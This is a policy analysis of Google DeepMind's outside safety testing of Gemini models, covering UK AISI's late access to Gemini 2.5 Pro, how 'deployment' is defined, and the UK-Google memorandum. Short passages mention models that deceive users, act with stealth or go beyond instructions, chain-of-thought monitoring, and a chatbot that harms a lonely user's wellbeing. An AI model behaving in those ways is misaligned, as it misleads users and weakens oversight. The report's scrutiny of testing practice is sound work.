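The UK institute did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro before its first public release, an experimental version that Google put out on 25 March 2025. Five months later, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after that date. TIME doesn't report how long after, so it is unclear whether the institute had the model before the commercial release in June.

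### A chronology of access

Most of the dates below come from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline that the campaign group PauseAI published with an open letter on the subject.

| Date | Event | What Google disclosed about outside access |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | Nothing |
| 2 April | Google sends Fortune a statement on its testing | Nothing about governments |
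| 16 April | Google publishes a model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Google updates the card | It uses outside testers, whom it doesn't name |
| 6 May | Date of Preview 05-06, the version the paid testers used | Nothing new |
| June | 2.5 Pro becomes generally available, and Google publishes outside findings | The testers included civil society and commercial groups |
| 29 August | UK parliamentarians publish an open letter, and Google replies | UK AISI had the model, but only after 25 March; three firms also tested it |
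| Late 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes Google's survey answers | The version the paid testers used and the length of their access |

### What Google told Fortune in April

Fortune asked whether Google had submitted the model to UK AISI or the US AI Safety Institute. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson didn't answer the question, but wrote that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations".

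PauseAI has described this reply in two ways. In the timeline that accompanies the letter, it writes that Google reported internal testing "within Google". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI's web version of the timeline, says only that Google reported "pre-release testing". The web version is closer to the original, because Google wrote "including" and so did not say that all its testing was internal.

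But Google didn't claim any outside testing either, and both kinds of test it listed were its own. Google notes in its May model card that the people who run assurance evaluations are outside the model's development team, but they are still part of the company. If Google had already sent the model to a government, it would also have had an obvious reason to say so when a journalist asked.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that in mid-April Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, guessed from the thin model card that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished and decided to hold back the results until a wider release.

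### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories came from at least ten parties and sat in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, and the list has since grown to 63 names. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken promises too, and that his group had picked Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

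The signatories accused Google of releasing the model without the transparency that clause VIII of the Seoul commitments requires, which they called "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had refused to confirm to journalists whether government agencies such as UK AISI took part in the testing. They cited three promises from Seoul:

- to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate;
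- to be open with the public about testing;
- to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved.

They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timeline for its future safety reports. They also asked it to state which government agencies and outside firms were involved in testing each release, and exactly when.

The letter's signatories did not ask Google to give UK AISI access before a release. When they signed, they didn't know that the institute had received 2.5 Pro late, because Google's admission first appeared in TIME's article about the letter.

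### Google's reply

Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In a statement to TIME and to Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*), it said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", as part of its development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting, and told TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

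Someone who read only the statement could easily conclude that UK AISI tested the model before its public release. The statement may still be accurate, because Google kept developing 2.5 Pro after March and the institute could have tested an interim version before the June release. Only TIME reports that the institute got access after the public did, and it paraphrases Google without quoting it. But TIME's account is probably right, because Google had no reason to invent a fact that made it look worse.

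TIME reports the timing for UK AISI but not for the three firms. According to Google's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest "pre-deployment" test of Preview 05-06 took at most five weeks. If it ended on 6 May, it began no earlier than 1 April, a week after Gemini 2.5 Pro's public release. Google therefore seems to call testing "pre-deployment" when it comes before a later stage of release, even if the public already has an earlier version.

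In June, Google mentioned outside tests on "early versions", but it also called Preview 05-06 an early version, so the mention doesn't show that anyone had the model sooner.

### Did Google fail to disclose who tested the model?

This is the best-founded of the complaints. Between April and June, Google published a model card, two updates to it and a long technical report, but did not state in any of them whether a government had tested 2.5 Pro. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation of clause VIII. Nolan and Kahn were more cautious in April, when they wrote that Google was "potentially" in violation for not answering their questions.

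In its defence, Google could point out that the clause has no deadline and that the company did eventually give an explanation. The clause could also be read as calling for a general account of how outsiders take part, rather than a list of testers for each model. It also does not oblige a company to answer journalists.

These points would excuse a short delay, but they are less convincing after five months. Governments are the clause's first example of outsiders, but Google had left them out of both its general account and its account of this model. It could have dealt with the matter in any of those four documents with one sentence, such as "We have not given this model to a government."

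Confidentiality might be a better excuse for Google's silence. The Seoul commitments make an exception for sensitive commercial information, and the British government is reluctant to discuss the institute's access. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament about other companies' models, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. A request from UK AISI to keep quiet would have given Google a fair reason to do so. But there is no public evidence of such a request, and Google readily named the institute once the letter was about to appear.

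Google therefore probably broke clause VIII in the spring and summer of 2025, and partly repaired the breach on 29 August. Fortune had asked in April about both the American and British institutes, but neither TIME nor Nolan reports an answer about the American one.

### Did Google fail to give a government access?

Google shared 2.5 Pro with UK AISI. Clause I of the promises the parliamentarians cited gives no government a right of access, so those promises would offer little basis for a complaint even if Google had not shared the model.

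The UK institute had received earlier generations of Gemini, so people had some reason to expect that it would get 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn don't report whether it received those earlier models before their release, so it isn't clear that Google treated 2.5 Pro differently.

The British government never publicly claimed that Google owed it access. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over 2.5 Pro. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in a written answer titled *Google* that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with every major developer. Five days earlier, Clark had given the same answer when asked whether the government would raise the matter with Google. The government could have found out from its own institute whether and when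 the institute got the model, but it chose not to say whether Google had complied.

### Did Google give access too late?

The parliamentarians may have understated their case. They complained that Google had withheld information from the public, and TIME then reported that the institute had received the model only after the public did. A government testing body exists largely to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. UK AISI hadn't tested 2.5 Pro when Google decided to release it in March, so Google can't have considered the institute's results in that decision. On this view, Google broke the spirit of clause I, which is a more serious failing than an incomplete model card.

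Even if Google hadn't given the model to UK AISI, its paid testers could have had it earlier, because Google hires them under separate arrangements. The dates for Preview 05-06 make it more plausible that no outsider had the model, but they don't prove it.

Google's strongest answer is that no text it had signed set a deadline for giving a government access. The letter's signatories merged two parts of clause I, which makes the Seoul promise look firmer than it is. The words "before deploying" apply to the company's own risk assessment. A separate sentence says the company should consider results from independent evaluators as appropriate. If Google assessed the risks itself in March and gave the model to UK AISI in April, it could have followed both sentences.

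Late testing can still be useful. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) describes the institute as evaluating models before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers. If the institute found a serious flaw in April or May, Google could still have fixed it before the commercial release, but people using the experimental model would already have been exposed to it.

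This answer rebuts the charge that Google broke a specific promise to the institute, but it doesn't show that releasing the model first was a good decision. PauseAI describes 2.5 Pro as arguably the most capable model any company had released at that point, and early government access would be most valuable for that kind of model. Google hasn't publicly explained why it didn't provide that access.

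The parliamentarians could have made a stronger argument about timing by citing the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Google agreed to have outsiders do part of its security testing before a release. Nolan and Kahn thought those commitments almost certainly covered 2.5 Pro. The testers could be any independent experts, so leaving out UK AISI didn't by itself break the promise. But Google did break it if an experimental release counts and Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis and any other outside testers all started after 25 March. Google could refute this by publishing the date on which the first outside tester got the model.

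### What Google has clarified since

Google's survey answers added detail about the paid testers, but the Future of Life Institute's entry for 2.5 Pro mentions no government and doesn't say when any tester started. The same document records that UK AISI received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, so publishing such a date is evidently possible.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a ministerial answer of February 2026, refers to a partnership under which Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. This may well mean earlier access to later models, though "priority" doesn't specify when. The parliamentarians' request for exact testing timelines for 2.5 Pro remains unmet.

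## Does an experimental or preview release count as deployment?

An experimental or preview release counts as deployment if the public can use the model. Testing before deployment protects people only if it happens before they are exposed to the model, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce their exposure. But the Seoul commitments don't define deployment, so the same tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro can look early or late depending on which of four dates counts as deployment. Restricted releases, such as Gemini 4 Argon's first two weeks, are harder to classify.

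### Google's argument from the experimental label

On 3 April 2025, nine days after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because Google considered it an "experimental" release, according to PauseAI's timeline.

Google made this argument about documents and did not claim that testing could wait. A day earlier, it had told Nolan and Kahn that it ran its internal evaluations "before the model was released". But if an experimental release is too early to require a safety report, a company can say that it is also too early to require outside testers.

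The newsletter Transformer had argued against this view within days of the launch. Google promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", and a release can be public long before the product is finished. Transformer's author could not think of a more significant model released without any safety information.

Google also described the experimental version as a release. In its launch post on *Gemini 2.5*, the company called the model its "first 2.5 release" and wrote that it "ships today". Three days later, Google wrote in *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), "This week, we released Gemini 2.5 Pro". Developers could use the model in AI Studio, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the app. By mid-April, Google was calling the model a preview while making it widely available to American college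 students, as Kahn and Nolan reported.

Google's position has some merit. A trial model changes quickly, and Google would have had to revise a card written on 25 March when it replaced that version six weeks later. Google also published a card before the model became generally available.

The argument works badly for a model that never leaves the trial stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". If experimental releases don't count, Google never deployed 2.0 Pro, and its promises about deployment never applied to that model. Google gave 2.0 Pro to outside testers anyway, despite the experimental label.

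### How the main texts define deployment

Five texts matter most for Gemini, and only the two laws define the event that triggers their duties.

| Text | Wording | Does an open experimental release count? | Does a restricted release count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing before "release", reports on "public releases" | Yes | Unclear for testing, probably not for reports |
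| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Before deploying", with no definition | Unclear | Unclear |
| Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Approval before "general availability deployment" | No | No |
| EU AI Act | "First making available" on the EU market | Yes | Probably, if anyone in the EU gets the model |
| California's SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party "for use" | Yes | Depends on the main purpose |

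The Seoul signatories defined "frontier AI" but not "deploy", so the text doesn't settle whether public trials count. The best guide is their promise not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A company that judged a model intolerably dangerous and then opened it to anyone with an account would be breaking that promise, even if it called the release an experiment. "Deploy" should mean the same thing in the clause on assessing risks before deployment, so that clause is better read as covering public trials too.

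Google's own framework was the most permissive of the five when 2.5 Pro came out. If a model had reached a critical capability level, a governance body had to approve its safety case (the argument that the safeguards were adequate) before "general availability deployment". Read literally, this allowed Google to release such a model as a public experiment or preview without that approval. This didn't affect 2.5 Pro, because Google judged it to be below every critical level. When Google revised the framework in September 2025, it described these reviews as coming before external launches and extended them to some large-scale internal uses.

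Under the EU's AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act's preamble mentions programming interfaces as one way to supply a model. A free experimental model in AI Studio would therefore count if people in the EU could use it. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but that exemption is hard to apply to a model offered to paying subscribers in an app. The Act's duties for such models began in August 2025, too late to cover the launch of 2.5 Pro.

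California's definition is the most useful because it separates testers from users. Under it, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception covers giving Apollo Research an early copy to test, but not letting the public use the model to draft emails. A court would probably be sceptical if a company argued that everyone who uses an experimental model helps to evaluate it, because that argument would exempt almost any product with a feedback button. The law came too late to cover 2.5 Pro but applies to the Gemini 4 models.

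### Four dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google moved 2.5 Pro from experimental to public preview on 4 April 2025, according to a copy of Google's *Release notes*. PauseAI dates the preview to 16 April, when the model card appeared. Preview 05-06 followed on 6 May. Google announced general availability on 17 June in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025).

| If deployment means | Date | Had the paid firms tested the model? | Did UK AISI have it? |
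|---|---|---|---|
| The experimental release | 25 March | No known test | No |
| The first public preview | 4 April | Almost certainly not finished | Unclear |
| Preview 05-06 | 6 May | Possibly | Unclear |
| General availability | 17 June | Yes, but an earlier version | Unclear |

Only the last reading clearly supports Google's description of the firms' work as "pre-deployment". The firms' longest test of Preview 05-06 lasted at most five weeks. If it began when that version became public on 6 May, it would have ended by 10 June, a week before general availability, and any developer could have used the model throughout the test. The firms may have received the model somewhat earlier, but hardly early enough to finish before 4 April.

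General availability is also the least sensible date for deployment. Google said in its developer post on *Gemini 2.5* that the commercial version had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Under that definition, Google could have called an outside test that ended on 16 June pre-deployment, even though the public had been using an identical model for eleven days.

A more general problem with relying on labels is that they don't track changes to the model. Google changed the label on 4 April and 17 June, and the model on 6 May and 5 June, but never both at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the post that introduced the May version, told developers that requests for the March model would now go to the new one, with "no action" needed on their part. Their customers therefore got a different model under the same label.

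When Google changed the model in May, it reran part of its cyber evaluations and checked child safety, according to its May model card. It repeated the cyber tests because the March version had reached an early-warning threshold in them. For the other severe risks, it relied on the March results. Google therefore did most of its severe-risk testing on the experimental March version, which was supposedly released too early to need a model card.

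The 27 June version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) records a change in the model's "deployment status" to reflect general availability. This could mean that Google had only then deployed the model, or that it had moved the model from one kind of deployment to another. The second reading is more natural, but the wording is weak evidence of what Google means by "deployment".

### Gemini 4 Argon and restricted access

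Google first released Argon through its Fairwind Program on 30 September 2026. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Google vets the participating organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it.

Google opened access to the model on 13 October, announcing it in a post by Kavukcuoglu titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on the free version of Gemini still had to wait. That isn't a good reason to date deployment any later, because the price of a subscription won't stop someone who is planning an attack.

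This leaves two plausible deployment dates, 30 September and 13 October. The UK institute was still evaluating Argon on 12 October, so its work began before deployment only if the restricted stage doesn't count, and it may not have finished by 13 October. Testers who started on 30 September would have had nine weekdays before the later date, less than half the EU code's 20 business days.

Google's publications suggest that it counts deployment from a model's wider release. Its safety report for Argon is dated October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced its approach to the model's safety on 13 October. Google's list of model cards also supports this reading. The newest entry is from 5 November, but there is no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had been in restricted preview since 28 October. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both had cards in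 the same month they came out as public previews. Google seems to have treated public trials as too early for a card in April 2025, and now seems to treat only restricted ones that way. This is an improvement, though Google could reverse a practice more easily than a written commitment.

California's law may be stricter about the restricted stage. If Google deployed Argon on 30 September, its report on the model was due by then, and a safety report published in October would have been late unless Google had already published the required information in another form. Google could reply that Fairwind's main purpose was evaluation. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use early testers' feedback, which Google could cite in support. But the testers also had their own security work to do, and it is hard to tell which purpose was the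 main one.

Whether or not restricted access legally counts as deployment, testing during that period serves most of the purposes of pre-release testing when the danger is misuse. A vetted hospital security team is unlikely to use Argon to build a weapon. If an outside tester finds a way around the safeguards in the first week, Google can fix the problem before attackers get the model. Google had also not announced a date for the wider release, so it could have postponed that release without breaking a promise to customers.

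The case is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Vetting users does little to stop a model from deceiving them or going beyond its instructions. Security teams may even be riskier first users in this respect, because they have reason to connect Argon to sensitive systems. Google's own doubts about Argon's capacity for stealth are a reason for outsiders to test for that kind of danger before anyone else, including trusted partners, uses the model.

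A restricted stage also doesn't ensure that outside safety testing is finished before wider release. In a May 2025 post on *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it would give Deep Think to trusted testers before making it widely available. It released the model in August with some outside safety testing unfinished.

### What trial releases can and can't find

The best argument for trial releases is that they let a company find faults while fewer people are using the model. With 2.5 Pro, for example, developers complained about errors in function calling, the way a model sends requests to other software, and Google reduced those errors in the May version.

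Ordinary users are good at finding this kind of fault because it gets in the way of their work. They are much less likely to discover that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, since few of them will ask. The people who do ask and get a good answer have no reason to report it. Public trials are therefore a poor substitute for specialist testing of severe risks, even if they attract millions of users.

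Trial releases can also limit the damage from misuse. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* said that the free experimental version would keep lower rate limits than the paid preview. Lower limits give some protection against bulk misuse, such as writing thousands of phishing emails, but little against someone who needs only ten good answers about a pathogen.

Google can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government briefly forced it to suspend two models that were already public. But a company can't take back the answers its model has already given. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and check its safety later. Carmakers do test prototypes on public roads, but they use their own drivers rather than letting anyone sign up to drive.

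### A rule that would keep the benefits of trials

Developers differ in who can use a preview and when they publish its safety report. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, whereas anyone willing to pay could use Google's preview of 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published safety reports on the same day it released o1-preview in September 2024 and the "research preview" of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so labelling a release as a trial need not delay its report. However, OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles research from the web, came weeks after the tool's first release.

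The parliamentarians' definition, under which deployment begins with public access, is clear and would have settled the argument over 2.5 Pro. But under this definition, a company could give a model to thousands of business customers and still say that it hadn't deployed the model.

A better rule would borrow from California's definition and count a model as deployed once people outside the company, other than hired testers, can use it for their own purposes. The amount of outside testing could then depend on how many people are about to get access and how well the company has vetted them. Before a small restricted release, outside testers would test mainly for dangers that vetting can't reduce, such as deception and sabotage. They would finish the full set of tests, including attacks on the safeguards, before the company let anyone sign up. They would repeat the most important tests when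 the company replaced the model with a materially different version.

For 2.5 Pro, this would have meant full outside testing before 25 March, shorter tests before the new versions in May and June, and no extra testing on the two dates when only the label changed. But if a four-week outside test had started on 25 March, the public would not have got the model until late April, and Google would have lost a month in a very competitive market. Google could have kept some of the benefit of an early release by running a restricted trial during those weeks, much as it did with Argon.

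Companies could still avoid the rule. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Kahn and Nolan, and a definition of deployment would not rule out that excuse. Frequent updates would also cause disputes over which changes are material. Google offered a partial answer in April 2025, when it promised in the first card for 2.5 Pro to publish extra reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", regardless of what it called a release. The same notice in the May card omits this promise.

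## How has Google DeepMind worked with the UK AI Security Institute?

Google DeepMind says it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test its most capable models since the institute was founded in November 2023. The work is voluntary. In a December 2025 memorandum, Google promised the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the promise isn't legally binding and doesn't mention access before release. The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October 2026, the day before Google opened the model to the public.

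| Model | Did the institute get it? | Before the public did? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models before 2.5 Pro | Yes, according to Fortune | Not reported |
| 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Yes | No |
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | Very likely | Probably, but the government wouldn't confirm it |
| 4 Argon (September 2026) | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not before the restricted release |

### The first two years

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the new institute as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. That is hard to do if the institute first sees a model on launch day, so from the start it needed early access, which it had to persuade companies to give. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, a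 speech from February 2025, describes the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers.

The AI Security Institute began testing models before deployment within about three months of its founding. It announced this in a February 2024 progress report, where it also said it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. In May 2024 it reported on tests of leading models' safeguards and their cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. Its website also listed "priority access to top models" among its resources, and the government and Google later used much the same phrase in their memorandum.

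Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has partnered with the institute "since its inception in November 2023 to test our most capable models". Google released Gemini 1.0 a month later, so the institute may have tested every generation of Gemini. However, the partnership has not guaranteed timely access, since Google handed over 2.5 Pro late.

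The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Gemini among the models in which the institute's roughly 100 employees found major safety gaps. The institute shares its results with the developers, and one of its researchers, Davies, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix the problems and then "report something back to us". This is good evidence that the arrangement has some practical use, because a developer that only wanted publicity would have little reason to report its fixes. However, Davies was describing the companies in general, and the article doesn't specify which Gemini model had the gaps or whether Google closed them.

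### What the government's memorandum promises

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* dates from 11 December 2025. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, signed it for the government and Demis Hassabis signed for Google DeepMind. It covers public services, scientific research and AI security. Its only passage on access to models is the second half of a sentence, which says the two sides will carry out joint research on safety, security and resilience, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models".

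"Priority" is vague here. It could mean that the institute gets each model before the public does, gets larger query quotas after release, or gets faster answers when it asks for help. The same memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to several Google research tools, including AlphaGenome and AlphaEvolve, which Google had already announced. There, "priority" probably means that the scientists will get access sooner than most other users, since they can't be the first to hear of tools that are already public knowledge.

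The word "technical" is no clearer. The memorandum doesn't mention a helpful-only model, the ability to fine-tune, or a view of Gemini's full reasoning, all of which the institute could reasonably hope for. It also doesn't set a minimum length for a test or commit either side to publish the results. Google could therefore give the institute an ordinary account one day before a launch and claim to have met its commitment.

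A clearer promise would be just as hard to enforce, since the government describes the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding". The memorandum lasts for 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about December 2028. It is also "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", which allows a separate contract with firmer terms. The institute and Google would probably need such a contract to cover confidentiality, but it wouldn't have to give the institute a right to access a model.

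The memorandum improves on the Seoul commitments, which gave no government a claim to test Google's models. It says that Google will provide access to one named government body, the UK AI Security Institute. If Google released several frontier models without ever giving the institute access to any of them, it would break this promise but not the Seoul commitments.

The memorandum also covers other work that the British government wants from Google. The two sides will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. They also plan to support automated laboratories in the UK. The institute is part of the department that signed the memorandum, so the people who test Gemini work under a minister who also hopes to see it used in schools and government offices.

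This could make ministers slow to criticise Google in public, though there is no evidence that it has softened any of the institute's findings. It could also help the institute, because Google has more to lose by annoying a government that may buy its products. The memorandum rules out activities that could create a conflict of interest in future procurement, but it has no similar provision to protect the independence of the testing.

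### The research memorandum

On the same day, Google DeepMind and the institute announced a second memorandum, which covers joint research. Isaac and Larter say it broadens a partnership that had consisted mainly of testing, and they list three research subjects.

The first is monitoring a model's chain of thought. Google and the institute had already worked together on a paper that called this a "fragile" opportunity, because models may not always reason in a form people can read. Better monitoring methods would directly help outside testers.

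The second is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but harms people's wellbeing. For example, a chatbot might keep a lonely person company, as asked, but leave them with less reason to see friends. Ordinary safeguard tests would probably miss this, since the user asked for nothing forbidden and the model wrote nothing that a filter would block.

The third is the effect of AI on the economy. The researchers will simulate real work tasks, which experts will check and score. The researchers will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how representative they are, and hope to use this to predict long-term effects on jobs.

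The two partners describe the agreement slightly differently. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists chain-of-thought monitoring and economic effects but leaves out wellbeing. The institute calls these areas "initial", so wellbeing may come later. The accounts also differ on access. Isaac and Larter say that Google will share "our proprietary models, data and ideas", whereas the institute mentions only data and ideas. This may be an accident of drafting, but any claim that the research memorandum promises access to models relies on Google's summary of it.

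Neither partner describes the research memorandum as binding or mentions a deadline for Google to share a model. Research access also serves a different purpose from pre-release testing. A researcher studying how well monitoring works might prefer an older model that stays the same for six months, but testing that model would not show whether one launching next week is safe.

### Gemini 3 and the refusal to give a "running commentary"

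The best public evidence that the institute received Gemini 3 before its release is a question in Parliament. On 2 January 2026, an MP took it as given that Google DeepMind had provided "pre-deployment access" to Gemini 3 for safety testing, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute equivalent access to their latest models before public release.

Narayan, the AI minister, answered on 14 January that he would not give "a running commentary" and that the institute aims to publish results where it can. He neither confirmed nor corrected the premise about Gemini 3.

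The MP's premise is probably right. An MP is unlikely to have invented it, and three weeks earlier, when Gemini 3 was Google's most capable model, Isaac and Larter had written that the institute tests the company's most capable models. The minister's silence doesn't add support, because he would presumably have given the same answer if the premise had been false. Even if the premise is right, "pre-deployment access" could mean six weeks with a nearly finished model or two days with an early version.

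Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, before either memorandum existed. If the institute received that model before its release, Google had changed its practice since the release of 2.5 Pro without making a new written commitment. Google could reverse that change just as easily, because the December memorandum has no deadline either.

A government has good reasons to keep quiet about testing. If a minister confirms that the institute has an unreleased model, competitors learn that a launch is near. A government that wants to protect any of this information has to refuse all questions about it, because if it refused only the awkward ones, people would work out what a refusal meant.

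The British government hasn't done that. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. In October Narayan himself named Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers seem willing to comment when the institute has access, but not when someone asks about a possible gap. The January question also concerned models that were already public, so answering it couldn't have revealed a planned launch.

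If neither Google nor the institute publishes when the institute received a Gemini model, outsiders can't tell whether it arrived a month early or a week late, which makes Google's promises hard to check. The public learned that 2.5 Pro had arrived late only because Google told a journalist.

Parliament may learn more through its committees than through written questions. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee about its access to models. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he acknowledged that the institute didn't have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and said that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Narayan had declined to give this kind of information in January, but disclosing it caused no obvious harm. A committee could ask de Zoete for the same facts about each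 Gemini release.

### When Washington asked to go first

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that another developer, Anthropic, had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI poses risks to national security but could also help keep people safer.

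Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the request was made because "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

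The second half of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American agencies had finished with that model first. Anthropic's explanation was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes de Zoete's letter as saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute was therefore in the same position as every other foreign body, though that would still disappoint a government that had expected special treatment.

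The White House had asked only that American agencies go first, but this could have much the same effect as a ban. If a company has a model ready a month before its launch and the American review takes the full month that the federal vetting framework allows, the British testers get no access until launch day. The company could postpone the launch but has a strong commercial reason not to. Joint testing would avoid the problem, and the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

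The reports named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, so it is unclear whether the White House made the same request about Gemini. The official's reasoning would certainly cover Google, which is an American company, and the British memorandum defines "Google DeepMind" as Google LLC of Mountain View, California. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and some of the people who work on unreleased Gemini models are presumably there. It would be odd to keep a model from British government testers on security grounds when Google's own staff in the same city can already use it.

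The request had more force than its wording suggests, because a company that refused could expect an order to follow. Business Standard notes that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

Britain got the policy reversed within three weeks. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that Washington changed course after lobbying by Narayan. In his speech of 12 October, quoted by The Tribune, Narayan described talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and said the aim was to "retain" access to the most powerful models before their release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the outcome a reversal of American policy, while The Indian Express notes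 that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He expressed confidence only about "the latest generation of models".

### The testing of Gemini 4 Argon

Narayan confirmed in the same speech that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he wanted to ensure the models had "robust safeguards".

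He didn't say when the institute received Argon, or claim that its testers had the model before Google's trusted cyber defenders did. If the institute had started weeks earlier, it could have given Google most of its findings before the wider release on 13 October. If it started when Washington changed its mind, it had a few days at most, and Google would have released the model more widely with little idea of what the institute would find.

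As of 17 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed evaluations of several OpenAI and Anthropic models and one of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. No title or summary on the list named a Gemini model, but Gemini may still appear in studies that cover several developers, such as a test of seven language models on simulated cyberattacks.

The absence of a report may be because Google is less willing than its rivals to let the institute publish, because the institute received Gemini models too late for a report to be of much interest, or because the institute prefers to write about whichever model scores highest on a given test. The absence is therefore weak evidence about how much testing took place, but it does mean the public can't use the institute's work to check Google's claims about Gemini.

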